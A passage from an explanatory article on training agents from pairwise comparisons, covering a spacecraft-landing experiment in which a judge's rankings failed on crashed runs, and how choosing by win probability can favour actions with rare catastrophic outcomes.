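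Before training, the judge preferred the landing on the left in 98% of test pairs. But all five agents trained on its rankings crashed in every episode. An untrained agent almost always crashes, so early on the judge had to compare one crash with another, which the test had not covered. The descriptions left out the spacecraft's velocity and whether its legs were touching the ground, so the judge couldn't tell a near-landing from a high-speed impact.

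Yu added this information and trained five new agents.

| Training signal | Landed | Crashed | On the left, if not crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in reward | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| Reward that includes the requirement | 71% | 5% | 67% |
| Error-free comparisons every 20 steps | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Judge, first descriptions | 0% | 100% | – |
| Judge, fuller descriptions | 27% | 30% | 99% |

All five new agents learned to finish on the left, so the judge conveyed a requirement missing from the built-in reward. But they landed in only 27% of episodes and ran out of time in another 43%. Even with the fuller descriptions, the judge ranked closely matched crashes correctly only 53% of the time. Agents given error-free comparisons landed far more often, so the main obstacle was the judge's accuracy on poor runs. An expert who can recognize a good episode may still be little help to an agent whose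 episodes are all bad.

### Rare disasters

Yu also warns about a choice between two actions. The first gives 0 for certain. The second gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The second wins 90% of the time, so the rule picks it, although its mean is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-20) = -1.1.$$

If the −20 were −20 million, the win probability would be the same.

In a test with five actions, one action won 90% of its comparisons but did not have the highest mean reward. None of the 20 agents trained on comparisons settled on the action that did. Agents trained on numeric rewards also failed all 20 times when a common method rescaled the rewards within each group, but those trained on unscaled differences in reward succeeded every time.

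The usual defence of the rule is that a ranking doesn't specify how bad the worst outcome is. The values 1, 0 and −1 have the same order as 1, 0 and −20, but with −1 as the worst value, the second action has a mean of 0.8 and is the better choice. In *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021) give the example of a medical treatment that can cure patients, leave them unchanged or kill them. Their basic algorithm would choose a treatment that cured 51% of patients and killed 49% over no treatment. They consider this understandable because the algorithm has no information about the distances between outcomes.

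The defence is right about the ranking, but it doesn't justify choosing the policy that wins more often. When a policy is compared with a certain outcome, this rule lets a chance of something better cancel an equal chance of something worse. The ranking doesn't support this trade-off over any other. Zap and colleagues criticize numeric rewards for letting enough cured patients compensate for a death, but their own method chooses by win probability, so it also lets cures compensate for deaths, at a rate of one to one.

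This trade-off is sometimes useful. Joppen and Fürnkranz describe a video game in which a character must jump over deadly gaps. An agent that averages numeric rewards may never jump, because a few deaths pull the average for jumping below the small reward for standing still. An agent that compares outcomes jumps if jumping turns out better than standing still more often than it turns out worse. Losing a life in the game matters little, so the agent that jumps is probably closer to what the designer wants.

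For the medical case, Joppen and Fürnkranz offer a version that considers the most important distinctions first. The designer might start with the distinction between death and every other outcome. The algorithm finds the treatment that best avoids death and discards any that a statistical test shows to be significantly worse at it. It then compares the remaining treatments by how many patients they cure. Cures therefore can't outweigh a known difference in deaths, but a treatment with a slightly higher death rate can remain in use until enough patients have died for the test to detect the difference.
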